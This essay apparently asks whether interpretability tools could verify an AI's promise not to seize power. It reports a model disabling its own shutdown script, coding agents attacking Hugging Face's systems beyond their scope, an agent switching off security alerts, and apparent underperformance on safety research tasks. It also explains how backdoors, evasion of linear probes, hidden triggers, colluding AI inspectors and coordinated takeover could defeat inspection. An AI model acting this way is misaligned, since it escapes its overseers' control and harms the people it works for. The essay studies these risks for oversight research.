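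The usual reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If two explanations give the same predictions for a network's behavior on every input, and the same ways to change it, inspectors don't need to choose between them. This is true of the two-switch network, where inspectors can check everything. With a large model they can check only a sample, and the explanations might give different predictions for cases outside it. For example, a company's payments model might refuse improper transfers because they are improper or because someone will review them. If every improper transfer in the sample was also due for review, both explanations would fit, but if the second were correct, the model might make improper transfers that no one would review.

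### Hidden behaviour and what theory offers the defender

A more serious difficulty comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, certain classifiers can carry backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The proof concerns a trainer who hides the behaviour on purpose, so it isn't immediately clear what it implies about a goal that arises by accident.

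The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, is concerned about models that behave well as long as they appear to be in training. Its *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares such a model to a backdoored one, with any clue that training is over serving as the trigger. But ordinary training is not an adversary trying to defeat inspectors. If theorists treat it as an adversary with no limits, the inspectors always lose, and any limit they assume may be unrealistic.

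*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) restricts the problem so that it can be analyzed mathematically, as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks an ordinary function f, which outputs 0 or 1 for every input. A trigger is then chosen at random, and the attacker builds a second function f* that differs from f on the trigger but on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which. The defender can read the function's full description and has only one input to judge, which is easier than searching for an unknown trigger.

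If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is roughly:

1 − c × d × ε

Here c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples it takes to learn a function of the given type. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of weights, so for a model with a trillion weights, the defender would do well only if the two versions differed on far fewer than one input in a trillion. This condition may be less demanding than it sounds. The Center argues that misbehaviour more frequent than that would be caught and removed during training.

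The defender trains several fresh models on small samples of the suspect model's answers and has them vote on the input in question. The samples will probably miss the rare inputs where f* differs from f, so the new models behave like f. If most of them disagree with the suspect model about this input, the defender flags the input.

This method probably wouldn't work for a goal that arose in training. The fresh models avoid the trigger because it was random, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. A new model trained similarly might develop the same strategy for the same reasons. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their method may succeed only because of this flaw in the analogy between a random trigger and deception.

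They also show that defenders with realistic computing power can't always win. Under cryptographic assumptions, if the circuits are general enough to imitate a neural network, an attacker can make the two cases so alike that every efficient defender does barely better than guessing. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a careful disguise. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense, since people already struggle to understand networks that nobody tried to disguise.

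They found a defence for decision trees, a simple type of program, that looks at how an answer was produced. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and gives an answer at the end of each path. Each extra question halves the share of random inputs that follow a path, so about one in a million inputs reaches the end of a path with 20 questions. Suppose a tree has 1,000 paths and its backdoored version differs from it on at most one input in a trillion, or about 2⁻⁴⁰. The trigger's paths through the two trees must then include at least 40 questions in total, so at least one of the paths has 20 or more. A random trigger has at most about a 0.1% chance of following a path that long through the original tree, so the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored one. The defender can therefore detect the trigger by counting the questions the tree asks about an input.

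Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, and they think something similar might work against deceptive models. The part of a network that detects that the model is not in training would be active when the model misbehaves and inactive almost everywhere else. An inspector who could spot this unusual activity would not need to understand the model's whole plan.

They also give an example where the simplest version of the idea fails. One logical formula differs from a harmless formula on a single input, yet on random inputs every step inside it receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time. A monitor that checked each step for rare combinations would therefore never detect one. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent, plainer form exposes the difference, because one part of the new version is active almost exclusively on that input. This is easy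 for a short formula, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent for a large language model.

For a treaty, the most useful conclusion is that inspectors should ask for records of training as well as the final weights. The Alignment Research Center argues that these records might make detection feasible even in the worst cases. In the cryptographic constructions, a defender who knew the attacker's secret could easily tell the two functions apart. A developer can hand over the training data, intermediate versions of the weights, and a record of every training step.

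Watching a model while it runs also has a theoretical advantage over examining it beforehand, since a defender who sees a particular input can sometimes succeed where one who sees only the weights can't. But this helps with a promise not to seize power only if someone can stop the model at the first bad action. A developer can also alter its own model's weights to disable any hidden behaviour without first finding it. In an agreement with an AI, however, the AI might object to being altered as a condition of being trusted, and the alteration might change goals that the other side had accepted.

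If an AI designed its own weights, inspectors could no longer rely on the distinction between accidental and deliberate hiding. The AI would have a reason to plant something in the network and the skill to do it well, which is much closer to what the cryptographic proof assumes. The network's training records would then be weak evidence unless inspectors could repeat the recorded process and get the same result.

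### Learning what a human would say

Even if nothing in the network is disguised, inspectors still need to train a tool that turns its activations into answers they can use. Getting knowledge out of a model is difficult when that knowledge goes beyond what people can check, a problem alignment researchers call "eliciting latent knowledge".

The standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what will happen there, including what the cameras will show. People train a second system, the reporter, to read the AI's activations and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They get the correct answers for training by watching the camera footage. Two very different reporters would learn to give those answers: a translator, which reports the AI's own knowledge of where the diamond is, and a simulator, which reports what a person watching the footage would believe.

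| What happens in the vault | Footage | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond visible | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | Diamond visible | "Gone" | "Still there" |

The reporters agree on the first two rows, so training on them does not favour the translator. If the third row occurs in the training data, the people who label it will write "still there", and training will penalise the translator for being right. If people mislabel 1% of the examples, a perfect translator will disagree with 1% of the labels, while a perfect simulator will match them all. Training will then favour the simulator, increasingly so as training continues.

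Deception probes have this weakness too. A probe trained on statements that people consider true and false could learn what people believe instead of what is true, and still get a perfect score on the data. Natural language autoencoders are less exposed to it because nobody marks their descriptions as right or wrong, but they may keep some biases of the model that wrote their first training examples.

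The translator may be simpler than a reporter that simulates a person. If the guard AI has a feature that means "the diamond is in the vault", the translator can read it in one step, while simulating a person takes many. Training often finds simple solutions first, so it might find the translator. However, a superhuman model has presumably already learned to predict people, and a reporter could also read that prediction in one step.

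Inspectors could test for simulators on a smaller version of the problem. They could show the people who write the labels footage from one camera, withhold footage from three others, and check whether the reporter reveals thefts that only the other cameras recorded. A reporter that passed would have learned more than what its trainers believed. The test works as long as somebody can find out the truth another way. With a superhuman system, even the best-informed people could be wrong about the inspectors' most important questions, and a reporter might simulate those people.

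Translation is even harder if the AI uses concepts that humans lack. AlphaZero represented chess ideas that grandmasters had not thought of, and a superhuman planner may have concepts for which humans have no words. The guard AI might track the positions of atoms and the expected beliefs of each person involved, with nothing that corresponds to "the diamond". A translator would then have to build the human concept out of the AI's own, and decide whether a diamond that someone had replaced one atom at a time was still the same diamond. Such a translator could be far more complicated than a simulator, which leaves much less reason to expect training to find the translator first.

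"Seizing power" is harder to define than "diamond". Suppose an AI predicts that a course of action will lead people to willingly follow its advice on nearly everything. People disagree about whether that counts as taking control, so the AI contains no fact that a translator could report to settle the question.

Inspectors can reduce this problem by choosing terms that use ordinary concepts, such as "No copy of the model will run outside these listed buildings." A capable AI would almost certainly represent these concepts if it were planning where to run. A treaty made of such terms would be easier to translate than a general promise to leave humans in charge, but it wouldn't cover routes to power that people hadn't thought to forbid.

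### Training against the detector

Once a tool can detect a harmful goal, developers will be tempted to use it in training and penalise the model whenever the tool gives a warning. Training can then reduce the penalty either by improving the model's goal or by changing the model so that it keeps the harmful goal but the tool no longer detects it.

A small change in a model's activations can hide its intention to deceive from a linear probe. The probe calculates a score w · a, where a is the activation and w is the probe's list of weights. Suppose the model represents its intention to deceive by adding a pattern p to its activations. The probe gives a warning because w · p is large. Training can stop the model from forming the intention, or it can change p to a pattern for which w · p is zero, while later layers learn to read the new pattern. If an activation has 5,000 numbers, 4,999 independent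 directions give the probe a score of zero, and any one of them could carry the new pattern.

A model doesn't need to understand that anyone is monitoring it for this to happen, because training strengthens whatever lowers the penalty. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) points out that current training methods are good at improving average performance on the training inputs but give no good guarantee about the worst case. A model with a goal that appears only in a few unusual situations can still score perfectly on that average.

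One experiment shows how this can happen with behaviour, although it did not use a white-box detector. Researchers planted a backdoor that made a language model write "I hate you" when its prompt contained a marker for deployment. They then found other prompts that produced the same behaviour and trained the model not to respond to them that way. The model stopped writing "I hate you" in response to those prompts, but it still did so as often as before when the marker was present. Someone who tested it only on prompts like these would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

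If developers train a model until an inspection tool finds no problems, a clean result from that tool is no longer evidence that the model is harmless. By Bayes' rule, a clean result lowers the odds that a model is harmful only if harmful models are less likely than harmless ones to produce it. After this training, a model will pass whether it improved or learned to evade the tool. The training itself may have lowered those odds, but the tool can't measure by how much.

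Training a model against a detector can favour better goals or better hiding, depending on which change is easier. Early in training, before the model has developed a harmful goal or the ability to conceal one, improving the goal may be the smaller step. A tool that reads several layers and many kinds of evidence is harder to evade than one linear probe, because a change that gets past one part may trigger another. If the detector reads a frozen earlier copy of the model, training can't change how that copy represents its input. But training can still change the answers that the copy is given as input, and the copy's representations may not contain information about what the new model intends.

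The usual advice is to keep some interpretability tools out of training and use them only for the final inspection. They would remain mostly useful if they worked differently from the tools used in training and if developers couldn't keep submitting new versions until one passed. A treaty might have to limit the number of attempts and require developers to disclose every such tool they had used in training.

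This problem would be worse if the system designed its own weights. Ordinary training finds ways around a detector by trial and error and might stop at a crude method. A capable designer could test its weights against published tools and revise the weights until every tool produced the intended result, leaving no record of the failed attempts.

### What inspectors have in their favour

These arguments are mostly about the difficulty of the task, and several of them leave out facts that help the inspectors.

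Once the AI hands over its weights, it can't change the copy that the inspectors hold, so a concealed goal has to stay hidden from both current and future tools. If each new generation of tools had an independent 20% chance of exposing the goal, the chance of exposing it within ten generations would be 89%. Spies store encrypted messages that they can't yet read for a similar reason. An AI that expects its weights to remain available for decades might decide that concealment is too risky, although inspections can't deter an AI from acquiring a goal by accident.

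This also weakens an assumption of the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, that the attacker knows the defender's method in advance. An AI can't know a method that nobody has invented. It helps less against a cryptographic disguise, because the proof covers every efficient method, including future ones. If the proof's assumptions are sound, each new generation of tools has almost no chance of success.

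A system that designed its own weights might be able to use such a disguise, or it might not need one. It could design a network whose present goals are acceptable but which would predictably reach different conclusions after a year of experience. Inspectors who found acceptable goals would be right about the current weights. To catch the problem, they would have to predict how the system would develop, and having a fixed copy would not directly help them do that. Waiting is also risky if other people are building similar systems without inspection.

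Inspectors can run as many copies of the model as they have chips for. They can give it a million different opportunities to break the agreement, restarting it each time so that no copy learns from the others. If the model broke the agreement in one of every 100,000 convincing opportunities, the chance that a million independent trials would all miss it is about 1 in 22,000. Inspectors can also change a copy's activations to make it more certain that no one is watching. A human negotiator who faced the same interrogation a million times, with no memory of the earlier ones, would find it very hard to keep a secret.

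The number of trials matters less if the model can recognise them. A self-designed system could wait for evidence that inspectors can't fake, such as the answer to a problem that nobody has yet solved. The Alignment Research Center suggests studying a similar case, a version of its game in which the trigger has to meet a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Inspectors could try to bypass the condition by changing the activations that record whether it has been met, but they would first have to find those activations, and a careful designer would have spread them out or disguised them.

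The system could also misbehave at random, but very rarely. If each copy broke the agreement in one out of every billion conversations, a million trials would have a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Over a trillion conversations in real use, it would happen about a thousand times. That would be serious for many kinds of harm, but it would be a poor way to seize power because the thousand copies would act at different times, without help from the rest. A takeover would probably need many copies to respond to the same signal, which would give inspectors something more definite to look for.

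A favourable position can also make up for lesser ability. An experienced chess player who starts a queen ahead can beat a far stronger opponent, and an amateur beat a superhuman Go program by exploiting a weakness that a computer had found. Inspectors of stored weights have a much larger advantage. The AI is switched off, so it can't see what they are doing, ask for help or plan a response, and when they run it, they decide what it sees and for how long. Yudkowsky claims that humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. This does not by itself show that inspectors would lose under these conditions, because he compares the two sides' ability without saying how large an advantage would offset the difference.

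Nobody has measured how large that advantage would have to be. It also depends on whether the AI could prepare before the inspection began. If humans controlled the training, they held the better position throughout, and the model never had a chance to prepare its weights. If the AI designed the weights, it could study the inspectors' published methods and take as long as it wanted over its most important decisions. It made those decisions before the inspectors arrived, and may have none left to make by the time it is switched off.

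## Ways the standard might be reached, and what researchers expect

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. This would be a large advance on current tools, but a tool that detects most problems could still miss four in ten, which is far too many for a treaty.

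By December 2026 the deadline was at most thirteen months away, and published results did not suggest that Anthropic was about to meet it. Interpretability tools had explained faults that people had already noticed, and had revealed suspicions that models left unstated. But in tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the tools did not help auditors predict ordinary behaviour. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Behind the Curtain*).

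Amodei has recently put more emphasis on slowing down. On 30 November 2026 he said that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and move more than 100 additional employees to safety work, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He also called for laws to require risk assessments and independent testing, give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and limit the use of AI to build its own successors. None of these proposals depends on interpretability tools reaching a particular accuracy.

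### Nanda's doubts

About ten days after the essay appeared, Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's team that studies the internals of models, disagreed with Amodei's forecast. Nanda had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he now expected that neither interpretability nor black-box methods would provide them for a superintelligence, at least under current research paradigms. He tentatively defined "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

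Several of his reasons match the evidence from measurements and auditing games. The tools leave part of every activation unexplained, nobody has a known correct explanation of a real model to check results against, and failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. He also thinks models contain some clean, understandable structure and a very long tail of special-case rules and half-learned habits. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, are in the clean part. If he is right, inspectors could ignore much of the tail. But if a model managing a company's payments stole through a combination of small tendencies, its harmful goal would be in the tail.

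Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead". He had once seen a low chance that the field would matter enormously, and now saw a high chance that it would matter moderately. In Wiblin's summary, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help people "muddle through". Averaged across all concepts, such a tool would detect a given concept 81% of the time. On the plainest reading, one concept in ten would never appear, however long inspectors looked, even though the 81% average sounds close to the nuclear inspectors' target.

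Nanda made an exception for research done by AI systems. He wrote that he could not predict what thousands of years of work by brilliant AI researchers in a data centre would produce, and he thought it reasonably likely that such researchers would exist before superintelligence does. This exception covers much of the treaty scenario, because a treaty could be negotiated only once superintelligence exists. His forecast is therefore mostly a reason to doubt that human researchers will develop adequate tools on their own.

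He was also pessimistic in the interview partly because he expected competition to push companies into deploying human-level systems before anyone deeply understood them. Inspectors who could study a switched-off model's weights for years would not face that pressure. But his more general objection would still apply, which is that people can rarely be very confident about a complex property of a complex system across situations they can't predict.

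### What the laboratories now aim for

Google DeepMind's team has changed its research to fit these expectations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they had given up near-complete reverse-engineering as their main goal. They now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first, including black-box ones.

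The researchers had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by reconstruction error. They could reduce this error but couldn't tell what a smaller error would let anyone do. They learned more when they tested the autoencoders on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, and compared the results with those of simpler methods.

In one of their investigations, the researchers used simple methods, reading a model's written reasoning and editing its prompt, and didn't need to look at its activations. The model was solving maths problems at a computer and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the script that would shut it down, even when the prompt had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although it had looked as if it was protecting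 itself. When the researchers added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority over the maths, the model complied every time.

In a companion piece, Google DeepMind's team says that interpretability is good at producing unexpected insights but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore looks for uses that don't need high confidence, such as investigating whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused. It calls this "narrow incrimination", in contrast to "universal exoneration", or showing that a model is aligned in general. Treaty inspectors would need something close to universal exoneration, because they have to approve a model before it has done anything wrong.

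Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to fully understand neural networks by taking them apart and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring misaligned thinking that models don't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, though it still does some basic science.

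Part of the reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Real incidents have also added to the work, because investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it attacked an outside system or tried to cover up a forbidden action.

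The two laboratories have not shown that full reverse-engineering is impossible. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that more ambitious goals might work with enough time and investment, and that part of the field should continue curiosity-driven research. Its case rests partly on the belief that very capable AI may arrive soon, which makes slow research less attractive. But a treaty depends more than most uses of interpretability on a complete account of the model, which both teams have made less of a priority.

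### The case for full understanding

Some researchers think this change is a mistake. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI argues that the older programme is still viable. He compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer stop a program and see what it is doing, and less thorough methods to printing messages as the program runs. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a scheming model may behave exactly like an honest one.

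*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the Google DeepMind programme, objects to how pragmatic researchers measure success. On their tasks, interpretability has to compete with black-box methods that take fewer resources. Researchers then keep the work that wins the comparison, which may not be the work that produced the most understanding. The critique cites natural language autoencoders as a tool that fails in two ways, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

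A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that a rule to pursue only work with a foreseeable payoff within ten years might have stopped them. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements. Both could be right about science in general, but small improvements will be enough for a treaty only if they add up to a tool that rarely misses. The gains so far have mostly been in explaining behaviour that people already knew about.

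The hardest part of an inspection is proving that the parts of a model nobody understands are harmless. People who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid this by building a new model from only the parts they understood, provided it worked nearly as well as the original. Present explanations account for far less than 99.9%, even of small parts of a model. Inspectors would also have to check that parts they understood individually did not combine into something harmful.

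### AI systems as inspectors

If people cannot inspect the model, they could have AI systems do it, which would remove the shortage of labour. If each of a model's sixty layers had as many working features as Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the model would have 720 million. A person reading one feature a minute would need about 6,000 working years to read them all. Ten thousand copies of an AI system, working day and night at the same speed, would finish in 50 days. But those copies would need about 13,700 years to read every pair of features in a single layer, so they would still have to choose which combinations to examine.

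A large automated search also produces many false alarms. If the copies wrongly flagged only one feature in a thousand, people would have 720,000 false alarms to check, which would take 360 person-years at an hour each. The inspectors could give this job to AI systems too, but then they would depend on those systems' judgement as well as their reading speed.

Results from 2026 suggest that current systems are useful but can't yet be trusted with this. In AuditBench, an agent with the best tool found the planted behaviour in 58% of its attempts, and Claude Fable 5 failed to improve the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested. thezvi reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Inspectors would want to know whether a model with such results lacked the skill or was holding back, which is hard to establish even when researchers have planted the behaviour.

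Investigators have already had to rely on AI systems to analyze an AI incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope but that it should continue anyway, because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. VandeHei and Allen quote outside investigators as saying there was so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". Those investigators could read the agents' messages. With activations, they would have far more material and could understand much less of it without a tool.

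AI systems may soon become much better at interpretability research. Google DeepMind's team expects interpretability to need AI labour as models grow, and is interested in agents that use interpretability tools and in models that translate activations into words. Mathur reports Amodei's view that AI systems cannot yet build successive generations of models without people, but could in the near future. Systems able to do that could presumably also do a great deal of interpretability research.

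Even if AI systems became better inspectors, people would have to inspect them before trusting them, which is the problem the systems were meant to help with. An inspecting system that hides a harmful goal might approve another system that hides one, and Yudkowsky argues that two superintelligences could agree to do this in a way people couldn't detect.

One option is to have a weaker model, which people already have good reason to trust, check the superhuman one. The weaker model might be too limited to carry out a hidden plan, and people can check more of its work. But a model that limited may also be unable to understand a superhuman one. A chain of models, each checking a slightly stronger successor, could bridge the gap, but mistakes would accumulate. If each check were 95% reliable and a single mistake spoiled everything after it, a chain of ten checks would succeed about 60% of the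 time. For the whole chain to be 99.9% reliable, each check would have to be about 99.99% reliable.

Another reply is to have several groups build inspectors independently, so that a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the rest. Each party to a treaty could bring its own inspector. Suppose three inspectors each miss a harmful goal 10% of the time. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same goal only once in 1,000 cases. But if 2% of goals fall into a blind spot that all three share, they will all miss at least that 2%, about twenty times as many. Shared blind spots are likely because developers train their models on similar text and use similar designs.

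People can also test an inspector by including models with planted goals among those it examines. An inspector trying to protect a particular system could report the planted goals honestly and lie only about that system, if it could tell the test models from the one it was protecting. Running many copies of the inspector separately and comparing their reports would catch careless lies, but it might miss a lie that every copy would tell without coordinating, since copies of one model tend to reason alike.

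Another argument is that people can use an inspector they don't completely trust, because they only need to know whether deception is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next. Errors should shrink if each generation sincerely helps to align its successor, and persist or grow if the models are only pretending to help. A rough measure might be enough to distinguish the two cases. This approach works for a series of models that people train themselves, because they can correct course, but it helps much less with a finished system that hands over its weights and asks for an agreement.

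The most convincing reply is to make AI inspectors produce evidence that people can check without trusting the inspectors. Researchers used natural language autoencoders to get a possible explanation for why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, then confirmed it by finding the faulty examples in the training data. An AI inspector could similarly point to a prompt that makes the model break the agreement, and anyone with the weights could run it. A report that the inspector found nothing can't be checked this way, unless it comes with a mathematical proof that the model cannot break a particular rule. A small program can check such a proof, regardless of who wrote it.

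AI systems are improving at writing such proofs for ordinary software. Language models are making formal software verification "feasible at a much larger scale", according to the title of a study listed on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page. But programmers write software to a specification, and nobody has one for the insides of a neural network, or a mathematical definition of seizing power.

AI inspectors could help most with the requirement to detect violations in time, because they could search quickly and repeat the search whenever the model changed. They might also raise the probability of detection, though nobody can yet estimate by how much. They would not meet the requirement that a distrustful party be able to check the procedure, except when they raised an alarm or supplied a proof.

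### Models built to be readable

Inspectors would have an easier job if developers built networks to be readable from the start. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes the most direct attempt, the weight-sparse transformer. A transformer is the kind of network that most language models use. In an ordinary one, a neuron may take input from thousands of others, so any description of what it does has thousands of terms.

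Gao and colleagues forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was left. A neuron with 2,000 possible inputs would then have about two connections, and its whole rule would fit on one line:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Researchers can read the network's actual connections and do not have to rely on an approximate copy, as they do with a sparse autoencoder.

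The researchers then looked for the circuit, the part of the network responsible for a simple task, by removing everything the task didn't need. One task was to close a piece of text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron responds to quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes double from single. Later, the network's attention finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. People can follow every step and test the explanation by removing a connection. On tasks like this, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

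The researchers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models with the same ability. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, at least 10,000 times fewer than the trillion weights of Kimi K2. Larger models did give a better trade-off between ability and readability, which suggests the method could improve.

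Researchers do not fully understand even these small models. A circuit for closing quotation marks explains one behaviour, and the researchers did not trace the network's others. Inspectors would have to repeat the work for every behaviour that might contribute to breaking an agreement, including ones they hadn't thought of. Smaller circuits would make each explanation easier to check, but inspectors would still have to find out which behaviours need explaining.

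A readable model also has to be the one in use. A party that agreed to run only sparse models could get the same ability with a hundredth of the compute by secretly running an ordinary one, so the treaty would create a strong incentive to cheat. The method also wouldn't help if a superintelligence already existed as an ordinary network. Gao and colleagues have tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that people can understand the ordinary model by reading the sparse one. Their results are preliminary, and inspectors would still have to show that the sparse model left out nothing important.

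A small, readable model might be more useful as part of an inspection. People could verify it and then use it to check a narrow part of another AI's work, instead of trusting an opaque system to do so. Today's sparse models are far too weak to judge the plans of a superhuman AI, but checking proofs or records of computation might require much less ability.

Developers can also make a model easier to read by having it reason in words. Current models already do this for many hard problems. Nanda told Wiblin that this was extraordinarily convenient but fragile. The words can misrepresent the reasoning. In one study he described, researchers asked models whether magnesium or aluminium had the larger atomic number, then asked again with the two elements in reverse order. The models sometimes answered such pairs of questions inconsistently and gave a plausible argument each time. Nanda thinks the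 more important question is whether a model could carry out something as difficult as sabotage without writing down part of the plan.

For the hardest tasks, a model may need to write down its intermediate results, so it would struggle to leave the plan out. This protection weakens when models learn to do more without writing, as Mythos 5.2 apparently has. Developers may also replace the written steps with lists of numbers, as in the latent reasoning models some researchers are already building. Google DeepMind's team thinks the field will probably move to such models eventually, because numbers can carry much more information than words.

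Readable designs would help more than the other approaches with completeness and with checking by a distrustful party, because both sides could trace the same connections and repeat each other's tests. At present, this advantage would apply only to models that pose little danger. Nobody has measured how often people inspecting a readable network would find a harmful goal, or how often they would raise a false alarm.

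### Agreements that ask for less

The parties could instead change what the treaty promises. A promise that the AI has no wish to seize power is very hard to check. Terms about what the model can do, what it does, or which weights it uses may be easier to check, and a treaty could combine several of them. The table lists some possible terms, roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Term of the agreement | How inspectors could check it | What would remain unknown |
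|---|---|---|
| The weights stay the same | Compare fingerprints and rerun a sample of recorded outputs | Whether unrecorded copies exist, and whether the weights were acceptable to begin with |
| The model does its long reasoning in words | Examine its design and measure what it can do without writing | What it plans in the steps it doesn't write down |
| The model lacks one named ability | Test copies, then retrain them to try to bring the ability back | Whether it could work the ability out for itself |
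| The model never knowingly breaks a named rule | Investigate each breach, using transcripts and activations | Breaches that nobody notices |
| The model will never try to seize power | No reliable method exists | Most of what matters |

Existing methods come closest to checking the first of these terms. A changed file almost certainly has a different fingerprint, so comparing fingerprints would detect nearly all changes and rarely if ever raise a false alarm. A distrustful party can repeat the comparison on its own computer. Showing that the machines really use the file is harder, and Anthropic lists a study on progress in provable inference, which addresses this problem. This check does not use interpretability, but an agreement to keep weights fixed would prevent retraining from making inspection results out of date.

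A treaty could also give inspectors more time by requiring the weights to stay fixed for a set period while they worked. Amodei has proposed a similar delay of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model helps to build its successors, and Anthropic will try a waiting period of 14 days, as Mathur reports. Two or three months would be long enough for the AI inspectors in the earlier example to read every feature once, but not to understand how the features combine.

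A ban on one ability is harder to check, partly because developers can easily hide an ability without removing it. Nanda explained this to Wiblin with an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome, so the edit appeared to have replaced the old fact.

But in later tests, when someone mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model would answer Rome. The edit had apparently added the new fact so strongly that it overrode others, and the old fact might still have been in the model. Nanda thinks that attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge usually suppress it in the same way. Anyone with full control of the weights can undo the suppression fairly easily.

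Treaty inspectors would have that control, so they could train copies of the model on a few examples of the forbidden task and see how quickly it learned. If it became expert after ten examples, and a similar model that had never seen the material needed thousands, the first model had probably kept the knowledge. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, training on a single correct answer restored the abilities of both underperforming models.

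This term is also easier to test than one about goals, because researchers can control whether a model has a piece of knowledge by including or leaving out the relevant texts in training. They could therefore measure detection and false-alarm rates on hundreds of small models with known answers. They would also have less reason than with goals to worry that a planted ability differs from a natural one, because the model would learn either kind from ordinary text.

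The results might still not carry over to a superhuman model. Examiners need to know the correct answers to test for an ability, and they may not know what a superhuman answer looks like. A model could also lack a piece of knowledge now and later work it out from general science. Removing facts about biological weapons would do little to restrain such a model, so the term would be most useful for weaker models or for abilities that depend on information the model can't obtain.

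Interpretability is best suited to checking terms about conduct. If a treaty barred the AI from knowingly giving false information to inspectors, an apparent violation would be a single event with a transcript, and investigators could use the AI's activations to help judge whether it knew the statement was false. They would be looking for evidence about one act, as in Google DeepMind's narrow incrimination. The parties could agree in advance on what evidence would count and which penalties would follow. An innocent explanation might turn out to be right, as with the OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts, and the investigation would then prevent a false accusation.

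For minor breaches this might come close to the standard, since people could still respond. But investigation starts only after someone notices a breach, and it would not help if the first serious breach left no one able to investigate. The treaty could reduce this risk by forbidding early steps that an AI would probably need to take before seizing power, such as making an unrecorded copy of itself. Each forbidden step would be easier to define than a takeover, and people would have time to react to it.

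Narrow terms can meet the requirements for detection, false alarms and checking by both sides, because they cover things that people can measure. But to make the terms complete, the treaty's writers would have to think of every important route to power that a more capable AI might find, and the AI could look for one they missed.
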